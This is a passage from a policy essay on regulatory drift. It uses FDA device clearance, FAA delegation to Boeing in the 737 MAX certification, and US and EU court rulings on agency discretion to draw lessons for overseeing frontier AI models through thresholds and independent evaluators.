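Neither study proves that they did. Infusion pumps are cleared by comparison with earlier infusion pumps, which are riskier than thermometers, and matching can remove only part of that difference. Premarket approval, the fuller review, doesn't guarantee safety either. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, found that devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the hazard of recall of 510(k) devices. Devices that go through premarket approval are more dangerous products, so the comparison is weak evidence about which review works better.

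A company can still cite a recalled device as its predicate, unless the FDA itself removed the device from the market or a court found it adulterated or misbranded. Researchers on the first study told Medical Xpress (2023) that closing this loophole would take an act of Congress.

In January 2019 the FDA's commissioner and device chief announced another repair, which let makers of some well-understood devices meet fixed performance criteria instead of testing against an older product, called a predicate (Gottlieb and Shuren, in *Statement from FDA Commissioner Scott Gottlieb, M.D. and Jeff Shuren, M.D*). This deals with the chain problem directly, because a fixed criterion doesn't slip a little with each new device. The two officials also considered publishing a list of devices that relied on predicates more than ten years old.

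The FDA later dropped its focus on age. Its draft *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023) explains that an old implant may have a long record of safe use, which a new one can't have. This is consistent with the recall data, in which devices whose newest predicate was older had slightly fewer recalls. The draft instead recommends predicates that companies tested by well-established methods, that perform at least as well as expected, and that have no unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. These are only recommendations, and the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still listed the document as "Under Construction".

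In other respects the FDA has become stricter. It moved 1,477 devices into class III between 2012 and 2018, according to a law firm's note on JD Supra, so companies can no longer use them as predicates. FDA Law Blog's *Possible Major Changes to 510(k) Program Ahead*, written by industry lawyers, reports that submissions often run to a thousand pages or more because the agency expects more evidence than it used to. The FDA applied the same statutory standard, "substantially equivalent", when it treated the hip laxly and when it required these longer submissions.

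### Company employees who act for the FAA

The manufacturer of a new airliner must show that its design meets the FAA's safety rules. Private engineers were already checking some of this work for the government before Congress created the FAA in 1958. For decades the agency appointed them individually. Many worked for manufacturers but dealt directly with FAA staff.

In 2005 the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a system under which it delegates work to a company as a whole, and the company selects and manages the employees who act for the FAA. Boeing switched to this system in 2009. Congress pressed for more delegation in laws of 2012 and 2018, and the president signed the second 24 days before the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX. Delegation therefore grew mainly through open decisions by the FAA and Congress, so the growth itself is hard to describe as drift.

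The FAA had good reasons to delegate certification work. In 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that doing all of it in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Engineers who have spent years on a flight control system also understand it better than a government reviewer who sees it for a few weeks. And flying had become very safe. Between February 2009 and the first MAX crash, accidents on scheduled US airlines killed one passenger. Even the inspector general's critical report on the MAX, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), begins by crediting the FAA with an excellent safety record.

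That record is weaker evidence for ODA than for delegation in general. Most airliners flying in those years had designs the FAA approved before 2009, under the older system. Safety also depends on pilots, maintenance and air traffic control.

### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967 and approved the MAX in 2017 as an amendment to the same certificate. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and false readings set it off repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed. The crashes killed 346 people and led to a 20-month grounding, according to Shepardson (2021).

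During development in 2016, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful by extending it to low speeds and letting it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of the original 0.6. The inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew of the change but that key certification engineers did not, because Boeing hadn't sent them documents describing it. The FAA had also handed more of the checking to Boeing, delegating 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans at first and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

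The House transportation committee's own investigation, published in September 2020, found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed a response within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that any of them had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected.

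The inspector general's 2021 report is in some ways more worrying, because it found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. The FAA's guidance didn't adequately cover new technology in existing aircraft models, and the agency didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. HSToday quotes the finding that Boeing's ODA structure did "not ensure ODA personnel are adequately independent". The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations.

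Some of the FAA's ignorance resulted from deception. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the agency about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted the only one prosecutors charged. An honest company could still have left the FAA uninformed, because its engineers might share a mistaken assumption and never think to report it.

### What the 2020 law changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Under it, companies still choose the employees who act for the FAA, but the agency must approve each new one. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can change an aircraft's path without the pilot's command. The FAA can't delegate approval of certain critical features until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will react. The law also forbids managers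 to interfere with the employees who act for the FAA.

The law also barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for alerting the crew to faults, which the 737, an old design, lacked. Two versions of the MAX missed the deadline, and Congress let them keep the older system in exchange for some safety improvements.

An expert panel required by law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its ODA unit in ways that made retaliation harder. But managers could still retaliate through decisions on pay and layoffs, because Boeing pays the unit's engineers even when the FAA has approved them.

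### Two mechanisms to look for in AI oversight

These histories show two ways a standard can slip even when the regulator has no aims of its own and has not been captured by the firms it regulates. The regulator may judge each product against one approved earlier, so that the standard becomes whatever the last product achieved. It may also depend on the firm's knowledge, and so apply the right standard to an incomplete account of the product.

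In the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, comparison with an older aircraft and reliance on the manufacturer's disclosures made each other worse. The comparison gave Boeing a reason to play down what was new, and the FAA relied on Boeing to report it. According to the House committee, Boeing staff worried in 2013 that presenting MCAS as a new function would bring more certification work and pilot training, so they proposed describing it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. The hip implant may be a similar case. Witness testimony at a trial over the implant, which RAPS relayed from Bloomberg, alleged that when the implant failed the company's own safety test, the company "changed the protocol instead of fixing the flaw".

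In AI, comparison with a reference model is most likely to cause trouble under the EU Code of Practice's "similarly safe or safer" route. One warning sign would be exceptions to the rule that the reference model must have had a full assessment. Another would be developers citing one reference model for biological risk and another for hacking, as DePuy cited different devices for the ball and cup of its hip implant. A third would be a reference model staying in use after someone finds a serious flaw in it.

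A more direct check would be to choose some of the models that took the shorter route at random and assess them fully. If one in 20 would have failed, 30 such assessments would find at least one failure with a probability of

1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 0.79.

If the assessments kept finding nothing, that would be good evidence that the shortcut was safe.

Dependence on a developer's knowledge is harder to detect, because a regulator can't list the things it hasn't heard about. But it could record who discovers each serious problem. If nearly all of them are discovered by the developer or through accidents, rather than by the regulator's own tests, the regulator is dependent. By this measure, the UK's AI Security Institute looks fairly independent, since it has found vulnerabilities that developers then published, although the developers chose what to publish.

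MCAS also shows why evaluators should compare the version of a model they tested with the version the developer released. A developer might train the model further after the tests, or connect it to tools that let it act without supervision. If evaluators regularly learned of such changes from the press, they would be in the same position as the FAA's certification engineers in 2016.

The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019, and in September 2025 it began letting the company do so again in alternate weeks. This arrangement offers an unusual way to measure the effect of delegation. If later inspections find more defects in aircraft from Boeing's weeks than from the FAA's, delegation is probably lowering the standard. An AI regulator could test the independent verification organizations in the FRONTIER Act similarly, by assigning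 some assessments to government evaluators and others to the verifier that the developer chose. It would have to assign them at random and tell the developer only afterwards, because a company that knew who would do the next assessment could save its most doubtful models for the more lenient evaluator.

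## Court rulings: which kinds of drift judges stop

A developer that thinks a regulator has exceeded its mandate can ask a court to cancel the regulator's decision. People who think the regulator has done too little can sometimes sue, but their case is usually harder to win. Judges work mainly from the text of the law, so they are better at stopping some kinds of drift than others.

### How a court compares a criterion with its mandate

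Under *Chevron* deference, named after a 1984 case, American judges accepted an agency's reading of an unclear law if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a law means. If the law gives the agency discretion, the court determines the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them.

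Suppose a law tells a regulator to choose an "appropriate" compute threshold for models that could cause mass casualties. A judge would decide independently whether "mass casualties" includes deaths from a long power cut. But if the regulator chose 10^25 FLOP over 10^26, the judge would ask only whether it had considered the evidence and explained its choice.

Congress can also expressly delegate the power to define a term. The Supreme Court gave the example of a nuclear law that requires companies to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as the regulator defines it. An AI law could treat "dangerous capability" the same way. Some readers have noticed that two paragraphs of the opinion leave agencies more discretion than the rest suggests (Hickman and Wildermuth, 2025). *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (Mulvey and Pepson, 2026) lists how strictly judges will police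 that discretion among its open questions.

The change matters most when a law uses a term without saying who defines it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* gives the example of a law on the energy efficiency of "small electric motors". In 2010 the Energy Department decided that these included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers argued that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. A court found the law ambiguous and deferred to the department. Today a court would pick whichever reading it thought more faithful to the law, unless it found that Congress had implicitly delegated the definition to the department.

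Judges can still give weight to an agency's reading of a law if they find it persuasive. The Supreme Court has said a reading is especially useful if the agency adopted it when the law was new and has kept to it since. So if an agency changed its reading of "frontier" after new experiments, the new reading would carry less weight than one it had never reconsidered. This applies only to the meaning of the law, so an agency with discretion over a number can still change the number if it has good reasons.

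Courts defer much more to agencies on technical judgements. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. An evaluator who gradually tested models less thoroughly would be making this kind of judgement. Courts also do not treat capture itself as a ground for cancelling a rule. In 2019 the Court rejected the Commerce Department's stated reason for a census question as a pretext, but such rulings are rare.

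### When an agency goes too far

In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the workplace limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. It assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe and chose the lowest level it considered feasible. The Supreme Court struck the limit down in 1980. The leading opinion, which lacked a majority, held that "safe" doesn't mean free of risk, so OSHA had to find that the existing exposure posed a significant risk before lowering the limit. The opinion suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from chlorinated water clearly wouldn't be significant, while a one-in-a-thousand chance from petrol fumes might be.

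OSHA did the analysis and adopted the same limit, 1 part per million, in 1987. The Court had made the agency justify its number, which delayed the limit by nine years. The 1992 ruling on workplace chemicals applied the same test. An AI regulator that treated even slight help with a biological weapon as unacceptable could face a similar objection if its law used the words "significant" or "material" help.

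*Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) addressed a more basic complaint, that Congress had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) hardly any mandate to depart from. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't hand its lawmaking power to an agency, but it can delegate decisions if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. Industry groups challenged the EPA's 1997 air-quality limits, and an appeals court agreed that the agency had no principle for choosing an ozone limit of 0.08 parts per million over 0.07 or 0.09. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the law required limits "requisite" to protect public health, which the Court read as no higher or lower than necessary.

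The Court also held that the EPA couldn't consider the cost of compliance, because the law didn't clearly allow it. An agency can therefore exceed its mandate by being lenient for a sensible reason that Congress left out of the law. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by directing the Under Secretary to consider the effect on companies.

The more power Congress delegates to an agency, the more guidance it must give. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that Congress can leave a minor technical term entirely to an agency but must give "substantial guidance" for rules that could affect the whole economy. This requirement comes from the nondelegation doctrine, which the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) calls "remarkably lax." The comment notes that the Supreme Court has used the doctrine to strike down laws only twice, both times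 in 1935.

The Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a charge on telecommunications companies that pays for services to rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The challengers said that Congress had to cap the charge with a number or a fixed rate. A 6–3 majority rejected that argument. The law required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect "sufficient" money, which set both a minimum and a maximum. The majority observed that a numerical cap might be too high to constrain anything, while a standard in words could be strict.

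The law also described the subsidised service as an "evolving level" that the FCC should update as technology advanced. The Supreme Court accepted this because the FCC could still fund only services that were essential, affordable and widely used. By the same reasoning, an American AI law could probably require an agency to update its threshold, if the law also specified the threshold's purpose. A law like South Korea's, whose safety article gives no criteria for the compute figure, would be harder to defend.

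The case also has implications for independent verification organizations (IVOs). The Supreme Court allowed a private company to help the FCC by projecting the income and costs behind the charge, because the FCC appoints the company's board and can revise its figures before they take effect. But in 1936 the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers make rules for the rest. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would approve each IVO's methods, which would help in court. But if nobody in government could overrule an IVO's verdict on a particular model, the model's developer could argue that a private body was governing it.

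Courts have been stricter about whether Congress delegated a power at all. Adler, in *The Delegation Doctrine*, suggests that the Supreme Court has focused on this question and left the older limits on Congress mostly unused. One result is the major questions doctrine, which the Court first named in 2022. It requires an agency that claims a power of great economic or political significance to point to clear authorization from Congress. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that for this reason a scheme for approving AI models before release would need new legislation.

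Justice Neil Gorsuch defended the doctrine with a principal-agent argument in his concurrence in the February 2026 tariff case, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Recipe for a Republic* (2026). He noted that a private principal can correct an agent who oversteps. Congress can't do so as easily, because the president can veto the correction. If judges resolve doubts about an agency's power against the agency, it has to ask Congress for the power instead of keeping it until Congress takes it away.

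### When an agency stands still

The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts order an agency to take action it has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed. In 2004 the Supreme Court limited such orders to specific steps that a law requires. A duty to publish a determination every two years is specific enough, but a duty to keep the threshold in line with technology probably isn't.

*Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) is the best-known case of a court rejecting an agency's refusal to act. Environmental groups petitioned the EPA in 1999 to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The EPA refused in 2003, saying it lacked the power and that regulation would be unwise anyway. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that greenhouse gases were air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. It also held that the EPA could refuse to decide whether the gases were dangerous only if its reasons were connected with the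 Act, and that its worries about foreign policy and the president's other climate programmes were not.

The ruling only required the EPA to reconsider whether to regulate, and the first standards for cars followed in 2010, eleven years after the petition. By comparison, an appeals court rejected the benzene limit within a year, and the Supreme Court did so within three. Two famous cases are little evidence about averages, but in general a court can cancel a rule at once if the agency went too far, whereas if the agency failed to act, the court can usually only tell it to start work.

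When a statute sets no deadline, a delay has to become extreme before judges order an agency to act. Campaigners asked OSHA in 1993 for a stricter limit on hexavalent chromium, which causes lung cancer. An appeals court declined to intervene in 1998, then ordered the agency to act in 2002, after nine years of postponements. OSHA issued the limit in 2006. Fixed deadlines, like those for air quality, are much easier to enforce.

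Who can sue also matters. A developer that must pay for an audit has an obvious injury, but someone whose chance of dying in an engineered pandemic has risen slightly may struggle to show an injury that a court will recognise. Massachusetts overcame this obstacle in Massachusetts v. EPA partly because it was a state and was losing coastline.

Judges therefore correct agencies that go too far more readily than agencies that don't act, except when an agency formally decides to leave a rule alone. A court can then review the agency's reasons much as it would review a new rule. In 2009 judges sent back the EPA's decision to keep its particle limit at 15 micrograms. The FRONTIER Act's published determinations would allow similar challenges to inaction, but only by people who want less regulation. A court could tell the Under Secretary to reconsider a refusal to raise the threshold. It could also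 cancel an unjustified increase, but it couldn't order a cut below the statutory figure, because the bill gives the Under Secretary no power to make one.

### Experts whom the president can fire

Congress has often tried to prevent coalitional drift by protecting commissioners' jobs. Members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) served seven-year terms, and a president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired two Democratic members because keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

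In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6–3 on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held that the protection from at-will removal was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had allowed it. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, so the president must be able to remove anyone who exercises it. That includes anyone who writes binding rules, decides the agency's in-house cases against companies, or sues on the government's behalf.

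A commission that set binding AI thresholds would do at least the first of these. Dozens of existing commissions have similar protections, which now appear to be "on precarious legal footing", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). But in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court upheld the protections for Federal Reserve governors because of the central bank's distinct history. The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

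The Supreme Court denied that commissioners protected from removal had ever been free of politics. It said that insulating them from the president tends to make them more obedient to Congress, which fits Weingast and Moran's account of the FTC. But Congress and the president disagreed often enough to limit each other. After *Slaughter*, a new president can replace a whole commission at once, and the commission's policy can change substantially without any change in the law.

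Congress may be able to protect members of purely advisory bodies from being fired. The majority distinguished executive power from "investigative and informative" work that helps Congress, and said that Congress could set up independent agencies to assist with its own functions. That might cover a panel that tested models and reported to Congress, though the Court didn't define the boundary. Congress probably can't give AI experts both job protection and binding power over companies.

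Congress can still write rules about how a commission acts. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members or more than a simple majority for decisions. Suppose a five-member commission needs four votes to change a threshold, and the president's party holds three seats. The president then needs one vote from the other side. But if the president fires the other two members, the remaining three can't change the threshold, so the requirement prevents coalitional drift by making policy drift easier.

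In a concurrence quoted in the Pacific Legal Foundation's *Justice Gorsuch charts the path to “return, all the way, to the Constitution”*, Gorsuch warned that the president now also controls the lawmaking and judicial powers that Congress gave these commissions on the understanding that they would be independent. According to the Congressional Research Service, he doubted that Congress could take those powers back without a veto-proof majority. He, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented in the FCC case, so at least three justices would consider tighter limits on delegation.

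### What the EU may give its agencies

European law is stricter about giving discretion to specialised bodies. In the 1950s the High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, let two private-law bodies run a scheme that subsidised imported scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged the amount it had to pay. In 1958 the Court of Justice ruled that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use a court can check against objective criteria, but not a wide discretion that amounts to making economic policy, because the treaties gave that responsibility to the institution itself.

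The Court applied this more generously in 2014, in case C-270/12. The EU had let its securities regulator, ESMA, temporarily restrict short selling (betting that a share price will fall). Britain argued that this gave the agency too much discretion. The Court disagreed because the law tightly limited the power. ESMA could act only against a cross-border threat to the markets or to the stability of the financial system, and only if national authorities hadn't dealt with it adequately. It also had to consult other bodies and review each measure at least every three months.

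These rulings help explain why the AI Act's scientific panel sends alerts and the Commission makes the decisions. If the panel could set compute thresholds by its own view of the state of the art, that power would look much like the discretion that *Meroni* forbids. Courts would be more likely to uphold a power to suspend one model for three months, on conditions as detailed as ESMA's. The AI Office avoids this problem because it is part of the Commission.

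European courts can also rule on inaction. The Commission had until December 2013 to adopt scientific criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. It missed the deadline, and Sweden sued. The Commission said it needed to assess the economic effects first, but in 2015 the EU's General Court held that this didn't excuse missing a clear deadline. The Commission adopted the criteria in 2017. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to update the 10^25 FLOP threshold "when necessary", so a government suing over an unchanged threshold would first have to persuade the judges that an update was necessary.

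### Why a regulation can't follow a changing benchmark

A US federal agency generally can't avoid constant updates to its rules by requiring developers to use "the latest version" of a private benchmark. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) explains that a federal regulation must specify which version of an outside standard it adopts, and that later versions don't automatically become part of the regulation. Otherwise the benchmark's owner could change companies' legal duties without public notice or comment. The drawback is that the adopted version can become outdated, as OSHA's copy of the 1968 list has.

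Congress has more freedom. It defined "drug" partly by reference to current and future editions of the United States Pharmacopoeia, a privately published reference work. For toys, it adopted a private safety standard and told the Consumer Product Safety Commission to incorporate later revisions. The commission can reject a revision that doesn't improve safety, so a public body makes the final decision. The same arrangement would suit AI benchmarks, which go out of date faster than toy standards.

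Without such a provision, each new version needs its own rulemaking. Van Arsdale and Frazier report estimates of how long a rulemaking takes that range from six months to more than four years, and the average at the Food and Drug Administration is 3.5 years. At the illustrative rate used earlier, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 47-fold in 3.5 years.

An agency can skip some steps "for good cause". For decades one agency set weekly limits on sales of farm products this way, because it couldn't predict the market and the weather a month ahead. An AI regulator could make a similar argument about new models, but a court might reply that the regulator should have expected progress and planned for it.

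### A capability test instead of a compute threshold

Suppose a law covers models trained on more than 10^26 FLOP "or another amount of compute" that an agency sets to cover catastrophic risk. After three years, the agency decides that compute has become a poor guide to that risk and issues a rule covering only models that score at least 60 percent on a test of help with biological weapons. The law now covers a model trained on 8 × 10^24 FLOP that scores 72 percent, but no longer covers one trained on 2 × 10^26 FLOP that scores 41 percent.

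The rule now treats both developers in a way that better fits the law's purpose, but it would probably fail in court. The law lets the agency choose a different amount of compute, and a test score isn't an amount of compute. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that a power to update a compute threshold might not extend to other factors. It also notes that a regulation generally can't override a definition in the statute, and the agency did override one when it exempted the large model.

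The result depends heavily on the wording of the law.

| What the law lets the agency do | Likely result for the test |
|---|---|
| Set another amount of compute | Fails, because Congress delegated only the number |
| Enforce duties on "frontier models", with no stated power to define them | Uncertain; judges may choose the reading they find most faithful |
| Define "dangerous biological capability" by regulation | Probably survives if the agency justifies it |
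| Define "covered model" however it sees fit | Within the agency's power, but open to a nondelegation challenge |

Under the third law, the dispute would shift to the agency's reasons. The agency would have to explain why a score of 60 percent indicates danger, answer serious criticisms of the test, and consider obvious alternatives, such as applying the test only above 10^24 FLOP. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the repeal of a car safety rule because officials hadn't considered keeping only an airbag requirement. The agency would also have to name the version of the test and issue a new rule when models became too capable for that version. If the new definition suddenly covered thousands of small companies, those companies would probably also invoke the major questions doctrine.

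Now suppose the agency under the first law leaves the small model unregulated, and a biosecurity group petitions for a lower compute threshold. The agency refuses, saying that a lower threshold would cover hundreds of harmless models and that developers need a stable rule. If the law mentions either concern, a court would probably accept that answer. The agency could then lawfully keep a threshold that misses the dangerous model, even though it couldn't lawfully replace that threshold with a test that catches the model.
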